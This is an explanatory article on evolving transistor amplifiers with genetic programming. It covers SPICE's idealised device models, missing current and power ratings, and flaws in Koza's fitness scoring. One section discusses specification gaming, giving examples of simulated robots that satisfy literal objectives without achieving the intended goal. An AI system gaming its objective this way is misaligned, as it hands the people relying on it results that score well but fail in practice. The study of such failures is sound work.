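# Idealized transistor models and missing bias and power limits in evolved amplifiers

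## How does a computer evolve a transistor amplifier?

Evolutionary circuit design uses a computer search, loosely modelled on natural selection, to invent electronic circuits. A program generates a large population of candidate circuits, uses a simulator to predict how each would behave, scores each one, and makes new candidates by recombining and altering those that scored well. It repeats this until a candidate meets the target or the experimenters stop the run.

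Researchers began applying the method to transistor circuits in the mid-1990s. The best-known work came from John Koza of Stanford University, who had earlier developed genetic programming, a form of evolutionary search that evolves computer programs. In a 1997 paper, Koza, Bennett and colleagues applied it to eight analog circuits, including an amplifier, a temperature sensor and a computational circuit (one whose output voltage is a mathematical function of its input voltage). They obtained a satisfactory design for each on the first or second run. "Satisfactory" here means that the simulated circuit met the stated target, but it might still have been impossible to build or use. A practical amplifier has to keep a sensible steady current in every transistor and draw an acceptable amount of power, and neither can be determined from its output voltage. The simulated transistors may also behave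 better than any that a factory can make.

### Transistors, gain and the operating point

A transistor is a device in which a small signal at one terminal controls a larger current between two others. In a bipolar transistor, a small current into the base lets a much larger one flow between the collector and the emitter. The ratio of the two currents, β, is commonly around 100. In a MOS (metal-oxide-semiconductor) transistor, the controlling terminal is the gate. A thin layer of silicon dioxide insulates the gate from the rest of the transistor, so its voltage controls the current and almost no steady current enters it. Once that voltage passes a threshold, mobile charge gathers under the oxide and forms a conducting channel between the source and the drain. CMOS technology puts MOS transistors of both polarities on one chip.

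A transistor and a resistor can make a voltage amplifier. The resistor connects the power supply to the transistor, and the output is taken where the two meet. When the input voltage rises, the transistor conducts more current, the voltage across the resistor increases, and the output voltage falls. The textbook chapter *Transfer Characteristic of the Common-Source Voltage Amplifier* analyzes this circuit using a MOS transistor with a 0.5-volt threshold, a 5-volt supply and a 10-kilohm resistor. With 1.5 volts on the gate, 250 microamperes flow through the resistor, which drops 2.5 volts and leaves 2.5 volts at the output. These steady values with no signal applied are the circuit's operating point, and biasing means designing the circuit to set a suitable operating point. From this point, raising the input by 10 millivolts lowers the output by about 50 millivolts, a gain of 5.

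That figure depends heavily on the operating point, which is set by the bias voltage on the gate. With 0.4 volts on the gate, the transistor is off, the output stays at 5 volts, and a small signal has no effect on it. With 3 volts on the gate, the output falls to about 0.4 volts, and a small signal comes out smaller than it went in.

Engineers usually state gain in decibels (dB), which are 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the voltage ratio. A gain of 5 is 14 dB, a gain of 10 is 20 dB, and a gain of 1,000 is 60 dB. In *Introduction to Amplifiers*, a set of lectures at Harvey Mudd College, Spencer expects single bipolar stages in the course's circuits to have gains of 10 to 200, or 20 to 46 dB. A 60 dB amplifier therefore usually needs more than one stage. If wires join the stages directly, the resting output of one becomes the bias of the next, so later stages amplify an early error of a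 few millivolts.

Its visible result is output offset, the output voltage at zero input. Koza's papers call this quantity "bias", which can be confusing because it has little to do with what engineers mean by biasing. An amplifier's output can rest at exactly zero volts while its transistors carry unrealistic currents.

The most obvious way to bias a bipolar transistor is to apply a fixed voltage directly to the base. Spencer rejects this because the collector current depends exponentially on that voltage. At room temperature, raising the base voltage by about 60 millivolts multiplies the current by ten. A resistor in series with the base removes the exponential dependence, but the current then depends on the transistor's current gain, β, which drifts with temperature and with the current itself. Spencer's final circuit uses two resistors to set the base voltage and a third in series with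 the emitter, which makes the current nearly independent of β as long as β is large. In a simulation that holds temperature and β fixed, the extra resistors bring no benefit, because the fragile and robust circuits can give the same output.

Supply current is the current a circuit draws from its power supplies. Multiplying it by the supply voltage gives the power used. The MOS amplifier above draws 250 microamperes from 5 volts, so it uses 1.25 milliwatts at rest. Suppose a designer makes the resistor a hundred times smaller, 100 ohms, and the transistor a hundred times wider. In the chapter's simple transistor model, the output voltage depends on resistance and width only through their product, so the two circuits have the same unloaded output voltage at every input voltage, and measuring it can't distinguish them. But the altered circuit draws 25 milliamperes and uses 125 milliwatts at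 rest.

If the output drives a 1-kilohm load, connected through a capacitor so the operating point doesn't change, the original circuit's gain drops from 5 to about 0.45, while the altered circuit keeps a gain of about 4.5. A search that ranks circuits by output voltage alone would then rank the altered circuit higher, even though it draws a hundred times as much current.

For comparison, the µA741, a commercial general-purpose amplifier chip whose data sheet dates back to 1970, typically has a gain of 200,000 (106 dB), draws a supply current of 1.7 milliamperes and uses 50 milliwatts from supplies of plus and minus 15 volts (Texas Instruments, 2018). Its input bias current, the small steady current that the input terminals draw, is typically 80 nanoamperes. A later revision of the data sheet lists a typical supply current of only 0.13 milliamperes (Texas Instruments, 2026), so the older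 figures are a fairer comparison for circuits of the 1990s. Gain is one of fifteen electrical quantities listed in the 2018 table.

### Growing a circuit from a program

A circuit design consists of a topology, which is the set of components and how they connect, and a sizing, which is the numerical value of each component. Earlier programs could adjust the sizing of a human design, but Koza's method produces both the topology and the sizing. *The Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, a 1999 chapter by Koza, Bennett and colleagues, describes the method for six problems.

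The experimenters begin with an embryo, a minimal circuit that does nothing interesting on its own but contains at least one modifiable wire. The simplest embryo has a signal source, a source resistor, a load resistor and the wire. The source and resistors are fixed. Together with any other fixed parts the experimenters add (the amplifier problem has several), they form a test fixture around the portion that evolution can change.

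The computer evolves a tree-shaped program with one main branch for each modifiable wire. Running the program turns the embryo into a finished circuit. Some functions in the tree convert a wire into a resistor, capacitor, inductor, diode or transistor. Others change the circuit's topology, for instance by duplicating a component in series or in parallel, connecting a point to ground or a power supply, or joining two distant parts of the circuit. Small arithmetic expressions attached to the component-creating functions set the component values.

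One example tree in the chapter has two branches. In the shorter one, FLIP reverses the polarity of the wire, NOOP waits one step, L turns the wire into an inductor, and END stops development. The constant −0.657 sets the inductor's size on a logarithmic scale that covers ten orders of magnitude. The longer branch first turns its wire into a capacitor. A SERIES function then adds a copy of the capacitor and a new wire in series with the original, and each of the three pieces develops under its own part of the tree. A later inductor on this branch gets its size from a subtraction, −0.640 minus 0.749.

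Six functions insert a transistor with its collector or emitter connected directly to ground or to a supply. Another 24 insert one with three new modifiable wires around it, so that development can continue from each terminal. None of these functions has a rule about biasing or limits the current that can flow from one supply to the other.

Once the tree has run, the program writes a netlist, which lists the components, their values and the points they connect. The netlist goes to SPICE (Simulation Program with Integrated Circuit Emphasis), the standard family of circuit simulators, which Koza and colleagues modified to run inside the evolutionary program. SPICE represents each transistor by a device model, a set of equations with parameter values, and solves for the voltages and currents in the whole circuit. Many candidates make so little electrical sense that SPICE finds no solution, and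 these receive a penalty score of 100 million. They make up a large majority of the random first generation, but after a few generations SPICE can simulate most candidates.

The program then reduces the simulated behaviour to a single number, the fitness, and in Koza's work lower is better. For the 60 dB amplifier, SPICE performs a DC sweep, stepping a steady input voltage through several values and recording the output at each. An ideal inverting amplifier would flip the sign of every input and multiply it by the required factor. The fitness function adds up four penalties calculated from five output voltages: one for insufficient amplification, one for output offset, and two for departures from a straight-line response. SPICE has already computed the current through each supply, but none of the penalties uses it.

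Candidates with better scores then contribute more to the next generation, mostly through crossover, in which two parent trees exchange subtrees. Only subtrees of compatible types can be exchanged, so an arithmetic expression never replaces a circuit-building function. Mutation replaces part of a tree with new random material. For the amplifier, the search could also create subprograms that a tree calls more than once, which allows a useful piece of circuit to be repeated.

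The run was large for its day, with 640,000 candidates in each generation spread over 64 processors that ran at 80 megahertz. Each processor kept its own population of 10,000 and, every generation, sent 2 per cent of it, selected by fitness, to each of four neighbours. The amplifier that the chapter presents appeared in generation 109, after the program had processed roughly 70 million candidates.

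Koza's group stressed how little electrical knowledge they had put in, and their two filters are the best evidence for it. A lowpass filter lets low frequencies through and a highpass filter lets high ones through. The group specified both problems identically except for the fitness function, in which they swapped the bands. The lowpass run produced a ladder of inductors in line with the signal and capacitors to ground, a layout engineers have long used. The highpass run produced the same ladder with the inductors and capacitors exchanged, which is also the textbook answer. The fitness function can therefore carry nearly all the information about what the designer wants. That is an impressive result for filters made of ideal capacitors and inductors, but it is a drawback for amplifiers, because a requirement such as low power has few other ways to enter the method.

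### Good scores and impractical circuits

AI researchers call the general problem specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The definition doesn't require intent, so it can cover an evolutionary search, which only ranks candidates by a score. It does require an intended outcome, however, which makes the evolved circuits a less clear-cut case. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a loophole hardly matters to someone who is only testing whether an algorithm can reach its stated objective, and Koza's group was partly doing that. But the group also presented the results as the work of a general design method, and a reader who wants an amplifier to build can reasonably expect more than a circuit that meets the stated objective.

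An evolved design can score well and still be impractical when the score omits a requirement, such as supply current in the 60 dB amplifier problem. Krakovna and colleagues give a similar example from robotics. Experimenters wanted a simulated arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised that face without stacking the blocks.

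A requirement can also be included in the score but given too little weight. Fitness in these experiments is a sum, so an improvement in one term can offset a failure in another. The frequency discriminator in the 1999 chapter, for example, has to output half a volt near one frequency, one volt near another, and nothing elsewhere. Only six of the 101 test frequencies require any output, so a dead circuit that always gives zero volts is right at the other 95. Koza and colleagues multiplied large errors at those six frequencies by 200, which gives the dead circuit a score of 900. With the factor of 10 that they used for large errors elsewhere, it would have scored 45, and a half-working circuit with modest errors at many frequencies could easily have ranked worse.

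The score may also be sound while the simulated transistor behaves unlike a real one. Krakovna and colleagues count this as misspecification too, because they include the environment in which a system learns as part of the specification. Their example is a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. For circuits, the relevant assumptions are in the device model. Koza's group simulated their finished designs again with a commercial program, MicroSim, which guards against errors in their modified SPICE. It guards less well against an idealised transistor, because a second simulator with the same device model will repeat the idealisation.

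These faults need different repairs. A heavy enough penalty on supply current will remove an amplifier that draws several amperes, without any change to the device model. A circuit that draws very little current but works only if β is infinite would escape that penalty, but it fails when someone builds it or simulates it with a more realistic transistor.

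## What do simple transistor models leave out?

A SPICE user can leave most of a device model's parameters blank, and the program fills in default values. Many parameters that describe a transistor's imperfections default to zero or infinity, which removes those imperfections from the simulation. How closely a simulated transistor matches a real one therefore depends on which equations the experimenters chose and how many parameters they filled in.

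### The bipolar law and its defaults

The bipolar model is built around one exponential:

I = IS · exp(V/VT)

Here I is the collector current and V is the voltage between base and emitter. IS, the saturation current, is a very small constant that sets the scale of the current for a particular transistor. VT, the thermal voltage, is Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature, divided by the charge of an electron. With the constants in *Models of Semiconductor Devices*, a textbook chapter on SPICE, VT is about 25.9 millivolts at 27 °C, SPICE's default temperature.

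*Ngspice User's Manual* (Vogt, Atkinson and colleagues, 2026) lists the default transistor parameters for ngspice, an open-source descendant of the original Berkeley program. IS is 10⁻¹⁶ amperes and the current gain β is 100. The base, collector and emitter each have a series resistance, which represents the silicon and contacts that current crosses, and all three default to zero. Two more defaults are infinite, as York shows in a similar list in *Modeling BJTs in Multisim*. One is the Early voltage, which describes how strongly the collector voltage affects the current. The other is the current at which β starts to fall, so a default transistor has no high-current roll-off. The Berkeley release of the 1990s had the same values.

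With these defaults, 0.7 volts between base and emitter gives 57 microamperes, and 0.8 volts gives 2.7 milliamperes. Each further tenth of a volt multiplies the current by about 48:

- 0.9 volts gives 0.13 amperes
- 1.0 volt gives 6 amperes
- 1.1 volts gives 300 amperes

The default model does nothing to stop this progression. The supplies don't stop it either, because a voltage source in SPICE is ideal and delivers whatever current the circuit draws.

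These currents flow only if something holds the base at the stated voltage. If a 10-kilohm resistor connects the base to a 5-volt supply, the base receives only about 0.4 milliamperes and the collector carries about 40 milliamperes. Koza's method didn't require such a resistor, so a candidate circuit could easily contain a low-resistance path across a junction.

### Ratings that the simulator doesn't enforce

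If the transistor carrying 6 amperes has 5 volts between its collector and emitter, it turns about 31 watts into heat. The onsemi data sheet *General Purpose Transistors* (2021) limits the 2N3904, a common small bipolar transistor, to 200 milliamperes of continuous collector current, 625 milliwatts of heat in surroundings at 25 °C, and an internal temperature of 150 °C. Each watt raises the internal temperature by up to 200 °C above the surroundings. At that rate, 31 watts would raise it by more than 6,000 °C, so a real 2N3904 would fail long before reaching that temperature.

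In the simulation, the transistor stays at 27 °C. The standard bipolar model calculates currents and voltages at a temperature fixed in advance, and the heat that the transistor produces doesn't change that temperature. Ngspice also offers a more elaborate bipolar model, VBIC, that can include self-heating, but Vogt and colleagues note that the user has to switch self-heating on.

Simple models also omit voltage limits. Above a certain voltage, a reverse-biased junction breaks down and conducts heavily. For the 2N3904, onsemi allows no more than 40 volts from collector to emitter and 6 volts in reverse across the emitter junction. The standard bipolar model has no parameter for either limit, so a simulated 2N3904 could withstand 400 volts without breaking down.

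Some commercial simulators can check whether a circuit exceeds its components' ratings, but only as a separate test. According to SIMetrix's *Safe Operating Area Testing*, the user must define the limits and turn the test on, and the simulator then displays any violations. Cadence's *PSpice User Guide* (2019) describes "smoke" parameters, which specify a transistor's maximum currents and voltages and are separate from the parameters for its electrical behaviour. Neither check would help an evolutionary program that reads only the output voltage. The program would also have to read the violations and lower the candidate's score for them.

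*Analog Flat-Level Circuit Synthesis With Genetic Algorithms* (Campilho-Gomes, Tavares and Goes, 2024) cites a bipolar amplifier, evolved by another group, that has a gain of 63 dB and dissipates 9.34 watts. That is an extraordinary amount of power for a small-signal amplifier, about as much as fifteen 2N3904 transistors can dissipate at their rated limit. The total doesn't show whether any single transistor was overloaded, because that depends on how the components share the power.

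### How the Early voltage limits gain

Without ratings, a simple transistor model lets a circuit use too much current. An infinite Early voltage can also make a circuit that draws very little current appear to amplify far more than it really would.

In the simple exponential law, the collector current depends only on the base voltage. In a real transistor it also rises slightly with the collector voltage, because a higher collector voltage makes the working part of the base thinner. York's version of the equation accounts for this with an extra factor:

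I = IS · (exp(V/VT) − 1) · (1 + VCE/VA)

VCE is the voltage from collector to emitter and VA is the Early voltage. The −1 makes no practical difference at the voltages discussed here.

The limit on gain follows in a few steps. A small change in base voltage changes the collector current by I/VT times that change. The transistor's own output resistance is about VA/I, since a larger VA means that the collector voltage has less effect on the current. The largest voltage gain that one transistor can give is the product of the two:

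(I/VT) × (VA/I) = VA/VT

The maximum voltage gain of a single bipolar transistor is its transconductance times its output resistance, which equals the Early voltage (VA) divided by the thermal voltage (about 25.9 mV at room temperature). The collector current cancels in this product, so a designer can't raise the maximum by increasing the current. With a VA of 74 volts, the maximum gain is about 2,860, or 69 dB. A model with infinite VA doesn't include this limit.

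A circuit with an ordinary resistor as its load never gets near this limit. Its gain is the steady voltage across the resistor divided by VT, so a 5-volt drop gives about 193, or 46 dB, close to the top of the range that Spencer expects from a single stage. Engineers often replace the resistor with another transistor, and the Early voltage then becomes decisive. A transistor can pass a nearly constant current whatever the voltage across it, so it acts like a very large resistor without needing a large voltage drop. Under the defaults, though, neither transistor has any Early effect, and the gain rises until something else limits it.

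With SPICE's default transistor, the only thing limiting an amplifier's gain may be a numerical aid. Parish (2010), in *Behavioural Synthesis of Analogue Integrated Circuits*, explains that SPICE places a very small conductance across every semiconductor junction to help it find a solution. The usual value is 10⁻¹² siemens, or a resistance of a million megohms. If the transistor carries 1 milliampere and nothing else is connected to the output, the gain is then around ten billion, or 200 dB. A real load would reduce the gain enormously, but the example shows how little the default transistor itself limits it.

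### Default, catalogue and real transistors

Koza's group specified the 2N3904 and the 2N3906, its counterpart with opposite polarity, and used catalogue models, which are sets of parameters published for transistors that anyone can buy. The phrase "default models" therefore doesn't describe Koza's amplifiers exactly, because a default model leaves every parameter at its default value.

Simple transistor models differ greatly from detailed ones. The Fairchild Semiconductor (2001) data sheet for the 2N3904 includes a SPICE model with a saturation current (IS) of 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ amperes, an Early voltage of 74 volts, and series resistances of 10 ohms at the base and 1 ohm at the collector. The model also includes the drop in current gain at high currents, which becomes important at around 67 milliamperes.

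With these numbers, the runaway calculation gives much smaller currents. If 1.0 volt is applied to the base and 5 volts to the collector, about 12 milliamperes flow into the base. The voltage drop across the base resistance is 0.12 volts, which leaves 0.88 volts at the junction. The plain exponential would predict 3.7 amperes, but the roll-off divides that by about 7.5, giving a collector current of 0.49 amperes. With 1.1 volts on the base, the collector current is 0.65 amperes, compared with 300 amperes for the default transistor.

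The table below compares the two simulated transistors with the real part's limits. The currents assume that an ideal source holds the base at the stated voltage and that the collector is at 5 volts.

| | All SPICE defaults | Fairchild Semiconductor's 2N3904 model | Limit for a real 2N3904 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collector current at 0.9 V | 0.13 A | 0.28 A | 0.2 A |
| Collector current at 1.0 V | 6 A | 0.49 A | 0.2 A |
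| Collector current at 1.1 V | 300 A | 0.65 A | 0.2 A |
| Heat at 1.0 V | 31 W | 2.4 W | 0.625 W |
| Internal temperature | fixed at 27 °C | fixed at 27 °C | 150 °C |
| Collector–emitter voltage | unlimited | unlimited | 40 V |
| Highest gain of one transistor | unlimited | 69 dB | not a rated quantity |

The catalogue model removes the absurd currents and limits gain, so a 96 dB amplifier, such as one that Koza's group evolved, would need more than one amplifying stage. But it still permits more than three times the rated current and nearly four times the rated heat. At 0.9 volts, the catalogue transistor even carries more current than the default one, because its IS is 67 times larger. A circuit evolved with this model could therefore have quite realistic gain and still destroy its transistors.

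Catalogue models also make the current gain, β, depend on the operating point. All About Circuits explains that if the user supplies only a value for β, the gain is the same at any collector voltage or current. Fairchild Semiconductor's model has a nominal maximum β of 416, but other parameters reduce it at low and high collector currents. If the Early effect is ignored, β is about 43 at a collector current of 1 microampere, 160 at 10 milliamperes and 100 at 100 milliamperes. An evolved circuit that needs a constant β would work with the default transistor but might fail with Fairchild's model.

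Even so, a part number doesn't determine the model's parameters. Altium's *Bipolar Junction Transistor (BJT) Model* includes another version of the 2N3904, with about twice the saturation current, a maximum β of 300, an Early voltage of 100 volts and roll-off from 25 milliamperes. It limits the gain of one transistor to about 72 dB instead of 69. The two versions are much closer to each other than to the defaults, but a precise evolved circuit might still behave differently with each. Some papers give even less information. Campilho-Gomes and colleagues describe an evolved amplifier with seven bipolar transistors and a reported gain of 55 dB, but list the transistors' characteristics as unknown, so a reader can't tell how much of that gain a real circuit would keep.

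### MOS transistors and the square law

MOS transistors have their own hierarchy of models. The simplest in SPICE is Level 1, also called the Shichman–Hodges model, which is the one that introductory textbooks usually teach. Once the gate voltage is above the threshold and the drain voltage is high enough, the current follows a square law, which *Star-Hspice Manual* (1998) gives for a commercial version of SPICE:

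I = (KP/2) · (W/L) · (VGS − VTH)² · (1 + λVDS)

VGS is the gate-to-source voltage, VTH is the threshold voltage and VDS is the drain-to-source voltage. W and L are the width and length of the channel, and KP describes how well the material conducts. The last factor corresponds to the Early factor in a bipolar transistor, with λ in place of 1/VA.

The common-source amplifier described earlier fits this equation. At SPICE's default KP of 20 microamperes per volt squared, a transistor 25 times as wide as it is long carries the amplifier's 250 microamperes when its gate is 1 volt above the threshold. Doubling this excess over the threshold quadruples the current, so current rises much more slowly with voltage in MOS circuits than in bipolar ones. However, the current is also proportional to width, and a program that can make transistors very wide can still evolve a circuit with an enormous supply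 current.

By default λ is zero, which again removes the limit on gain. With the manual's example value of 0.02 per volt, a single transistor whose gate is 1 volt above the threshold can give a gain of at most 100, or 40 dB.

Level 1 also omits conduction below the threshold voltage, where its square law sets the current to exactly zero. In a real MOS transistor, the current there falls exponentially, by at most a factor of ten per 60 millivolts of gate voltage at room temperature. Very low-power circuits are often designed to work in this region, and Level 1 can't represent them.

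Just above the threshold, Level 1 overstates how much the current changes with gate voltage relative to the current itself, a ratio that matters for gain. In the square law this ratio is 2/(VGS − VTH), which grows without limit as the gate approaches the threshold. At 10 millivolts above the threshold, it is 200 per volt. A bipolar transistor achieves 1/VT, or about 39 per volt, and a conventional MOS transistor can't do better than that at the same temperature. Level 1 therefore overstates the ratio at least fivefold at this point. A search that rewards high gain at low current would tend to favour these operating points, and a penalty on supply current would strengthen this tendency.

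Simple models are also less accurate for transistors with short channels. Electrons in a short channel reach a top speed, so the current grows more slowly than the square law predicts. The drain is also close enough to influence the whole channel. This lowers the threshold and makes the current depend more on the drain voltage, which reduces gain. Vogt and colleagues describe the Level 1 model as applicable only to long-channel devices. It can be a reasonable first approximation for a channel 10 micrometres long, but a poor one for a channel a fraction of a micrometre long.

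### What BSIM models add

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the BSIM (Berkeley Short-channel IGFET Model) family to deal with these effects. IGFET is another term for a MOS transistor. UC Berkeley's *BSIM3v3.2.2 Manual* (1999) presents BSIM3 version 3 as the industry-standard model for digital and analog circuits with very short channels. BSIM models include conduction below the threshold, the limit on electron speed and the drain's influence on the threshold, and their parameters can vary with the transistor's length and width.

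The parameters matter as much as the equations. A modern MOS model can have more than 100, and chip manufacturers normally supply a set fitted to measurements of transistors from a particular process. With such a set, a BSIM model represents that process. BSIM1 and BSIM2 had no default parameter values, so leaving one out was an error, but Vogt and colleagues show a one-line definition that selects BSIM3 and leaves everything else at ngspice's defaults. A paper that reports using BSIM3 therefore also needs to name the process or print the parameters to show that its transistors match a factory's. This matters in practice for work that evolved amplifiers with both Level 1 and BSIM3.

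Even when the simulator predicts supply current correctly, the fitness function has to account for it, because a process model doesn't specify how much power is acceptable.

### Speed and convergence

Researchers had a practical reason to prefer simple models, which take less time to simulate. If a more detailed model had added a tenth of a second to each of the roughly 70 million simulations in Koza's 60 dB run, the run would have needed another 81 days of processor time, or about 30 hours spread across all its processors.

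More complex equations can also prevent SPICE from reaching an answer. According to Parish, SPICE starts with a guess at every voltage in the circuit, replaces each transistor's curve with a straight-line approximation near that guess, solves the simpler problem and uses the result as the next guess. It stops when two successive results agree closely enough or when it reaches a set number of attempts. If a model's equations have a sudden jump, the guesses can alternate between the two sides of the jump until SPICE reaches that limit.

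Vogt and colleagues report that the Level 2 MOS model added short-channel effects to Level 1, but its complexity led to many convergence problems. BSIM1 also had convergence problems, because its polynomial equations behaved badly in places. They also report that Level 6, a simple model designed for short channels, takes about a third as long to evaluate as Level 3.

Failed simulations are especially harmful in an evolutionary search. An engineer can change a setting and try again, but the search has to score the circuit immediately, as Koza's program does with a penalty score. Parish points out that the search then has no accurate information about how good the circuit was, so it may discard a promising design because of a numerical failure.

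In 2024, Campilho-Gomes and colleagues simulated every candidate circuit in ngspice, which still took so much computation that they left out Monte Carlo analysis. This analysis repeats a simulation with randomly varied components to estimate how many manufactured circuits would work. They also left out the effects of the chip's physical layout.

The need to save computing time is a good explanation for these omissions and probably for the use of Level 1, but it explains the other idealisations less well. Parish notes that a small series resistance in a transistor can help SPICE converge, because it restrains the extreme values that slow the calculation. Realistic capacitances can help in simulations over time, although most default models set them to zero. Catalogue models already contain both, and the experience of Koza's group shows that including them would still be practical in a search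 through tens of millions of candidates.

Computing time is the weakest explanation for the missing ratings. SPICE already calculates the voltage and current at every transistor when it finds a circuit's operating point. Multiplying them to get the power, then checking the current against 200 milliamperes and the power against 625 milliwatts, would add a negligible fraction to the simulation time.

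## What did the evolved amplifiers achieve, and what did their scores ignore?

The amplifiers that Koza's group evolved in the 1990s reached high gains in simulation. The published figures are detailed enough to reconstruct much of the scoring and to work out which faults worsened a candidate's score.

### The 60 dB amplifier

In *Evolution of a Low-Distortion, Low-Bias 60 Decibel Op Amp*, Koza, Andre and colleagues (1996) evolved the topology and sizing of an amplifier made from resistors, capacitors and two types of transistor. An op amp, or operational amplifier, is a high-gain amplifier that engineers normally use with negative feedback, which returns part of the output to the input to oppose the original signal.

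The 1999 chapter by Koza and colleagues describes a 60 dB amplifier that had a gain of 60 dB and an output offset of 0.2 volts in a DC sweep. In a simulation over time with a 1,000 Hz signal, the gain was 59.7 dB and the total harmonic distortion was 0.17 per cent. Total harmonic distortion is the strength of the unwanted multiples of the signal's frequency that the circuit adds, as a percentage of the signal's strength. The amplifier's bandwidth, the frequency at which the gain has dropped by 3 dB (roughly 30 per cent), was about 79,000 Hz.

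The results at 1,000 Hz and above are the more impressive ones, because the search used only steady voltages and never tested them.

The score combines the five output voltages of the DC sweep as follows:

score = (target gain − G) + 0.1 × |offset| + |G₁ − G| + |G₂ − G|

G is the overall gain, the slope of a straight line from the first output voltage to the last, counted as positive. G₁ and G₂ are the slopes over the first and last steps of the sweep. In a perfectly linear amplifier, all three slopes are equal and the last two terms are zero.

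The 60 dB amplifier scored 0.178. The program must have measured the amplifier's offset in volts, because measured in millivolts, with a weight of 0.1, the offset would add 20 to the score, far more than the total. In volts, it adds 0.02. The other three terms therefore add up to about 0.158, so the gain fell short of 1,000 by less than 0.16.

Offset therefore made up about a ninth of the final score, enough for a reduction in offset to improve a candidate's ranking noticeably.

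### What the commercial simulator could check

Koza and colleagues simulated their finished circuits again in MicroSim, where they could catch programming errors in their modified SPICE and circuits for which it had converged to a false solution. They could also run tests that would have taken too long to run on every candidate, such as a simulation over time.

A second simulator is a weaker check on the transistors if it uses the same device models. It probably did here, because the two models in the chapter have the same names, Q2N3904 and Q2N3906, as in MicroSim's parts library.

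The results in the chapter cover gain, offset, distortion and bandwidth, and an amplifier with an overloaded transistor can have good values for all four. MicroSim could also have calculated the supply current, and anyone who checked it could have seen whether it was excessive.

### The 96 dB amplifier

Koza, Andre and colleagues (1996) presented a 96 dB amplifier. They wrote that the user had to supply only a parts bin and a fitness measure for the "major operating characteristics of an op amp". *Design of a high-gain operational amplifier and other circuits* (Koza, Andre and colleagues, 1997) reported that the amplifier had 25 transistors, a gain of 64,860, an output offset of 7.44 volts, a distortion of 7.07 per cent and a score of 938,427.3.

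That score looks terrible beside the earlier amplifier's 0.178, but the target had also changed. The numbers fit a target gain of 1,000,000, or 120 dB. The amplifier then fell short by 935,140, which accounts for about 99.65 per cent of its score. The offset's share depends on the unit, and the two non-linearity penalties must make up the remainder:

| Part of the score | If offset is in volts | If offset is in millivolts |
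|---|---|---|
| Gain shortfall | 935,140 | 935,140 |
| Offset, multiplied by 0.1 | 0.744 | 744 |
| Non-linearity (the remainder) | 3,286.6 | 2,543.3 |
| Total | 938,427.3 | 938,427.3 |

The 60 dB result suggests that the program used volts, provided the group kept the same code. The total can't confirm this, because the non-linearity figure is known only by subtracting the other terms from that total. The published gain also looks rounded to the nearest ten, which introduces an error larger than the entire 0.744.

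If the offset was scored in volts, it had almost no influence on selection. Raising the gain by one unit, from 64,860 to 64,861, improved the score as much as moving the output 10 volts closer to zero. Removing the 7.44-volt offset would have improved the score only as much as raising the gain by about 0.0001 dB. If the offset was scored in millivolts, removing it would have been equivalent to a gain increase of about 0.1 dB, still very little.

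Even a small difference in score can affect a search that ranks candidates. If two circuits had identical gain and linearity, the one with the smaller offset would have scored better. But crossover and mutation rarely change a high-gain circuit's offset without also changing its gain, so the difference in gain would nearly always have decided the ranking.

Non-linearity had more influence because the score measures it in the same units as gain. The slopes at the two ends of the sweep differed from the overall slope by about 2.5 per cent on average (or 2 per cent if the offset was in millivolts). Even so, a change that raised the gain by 1,000 and added 900 to the non-linearity penalties would have improved the score.

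A circuit whose output is always zero has no offset and is perfectly linear, so it would score exactly 1,000,000. By this measure the evolved amplifier was only about 6 per cent better than a dead circuit. The scale suited the problem poorly, because it badly understated the performance of an amplifier with a gain of 64,860. The target was so distant that the gain term dominated the score throughout the run. In the 60 dB problem, that term had shrunk almost to zero by the end, which gave the other terms some influence.

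Measuring gain in decibels would have changed the balance without adding any new requirement. The shortfall would then have been about 24 instead of 935,140, and an offset term of 0.744 would have been roughly 3 per cent as large. Later researchers have also combined the terms differently. Campilho-Gomes and colleagues give each objective its own score between 0 and 1 and multiply the results, so a very poor result on one objective pulls down the whole product. Most of their partial scores for quantities that should be small have this form:

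partial score = 1 − exp(−(desired value / achieved value) / weight)

Suppose the desired offset were 0.1 volts and the weight were 1. An offset of 7.44 volts would get a partial score of 0.013, and an offset of 0.1 volts would get 0.63, so fixing the offset would multiply the overall score by nearly 50. In Koza's sum, the same fix changes the score by less than one part in a million.

Koza's score had no term for supply current, so changing the scale or multiplying terms instead of adding them would not have made the score account for it.

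### A resting output of 7.44 volts

The published load was 100 ohms. With 7.44 volts across it, the load carries 74 milliamperes and dissipates 0.55 watts with no input signal. The µA741 typically draws a total of 1.7 milliamperes when there is no current in its load.

The load current gives only a minimum for the evolved circuit's power consumption, because some of the 25 transistors could carry large currents that never reach the load, and neither the output voltage nor the score would reveal them. If the 74-milliampere load current came from a 15-volt supply, the circuit would draw at least 1.1 watts, and about half of that would heat its transistors. A single 2N3904 could carry that current within its rating, so the offset alone doesn't show that any transistor was overloaded.

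The offset also looks less serious relative to the gain. Engineers usually describe an op amp's offset as the input voltage that would produce it. Dividing the output offset of 7.44 volts by the gain of 64,860 gives 0.115 millivolts, which is better than the µA741's typical 1 millivolt. The µA741's output would also be far from zero without correction, which is one reason engineers use op amps with strong feedback.

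However, a manufactured µA741 has to stay near its 1 millivolt despite differences between its transistors, while the evolved figure comes from one simulation with exact component values at a fixed temperature. If the supplies were plus and minus 15 volts, another 0.117 millivolts at the input would push the evolved amplifier's output to the positive supply. A bipolar transistor's base–emitter voltage falls by about 2 millivolts for each degree of warming, so warming by a tenth of a degree could be enough to stop the amplifier from working, unless the first stage happened to be balanced so that such changes cancel.

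### A sweep that doesn't fit the gain

The 1997 description gives the DC sweep as −10 to +10 millivolts, which is hard to reconcile with the other published details. Over that range, an amplifier with a gain of 64,860 would have to move its output by 1,297 volts.

This can't be a simple mix-up between the gain over the sweep and a higher gain measured in another test. Every penalty in the score is zero or positive, so a total of 938,427.3 against a target of 1,000,000 requires a slope of at least 61,573 over the sweep. With a 20-millivolt sweep, that still means an output range of more than 1,230 volts.

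In a steady state, a network of transistors and resistors, simulated or real, can't push any of its voltages outside the range set by its supplies and inputs. The standard bipolar model has no breakdown voltage, so a simulated transistor could withstand 1,000 volts, but this idealisation doesn't explain how the circuit could produce them. That would take supplies of several hundred volts on each side of zero. With supplies of plus and minus 15 volts, the largest possible slope over 20 millivolts is 1,500, so no candidate could have scored below 998,500.

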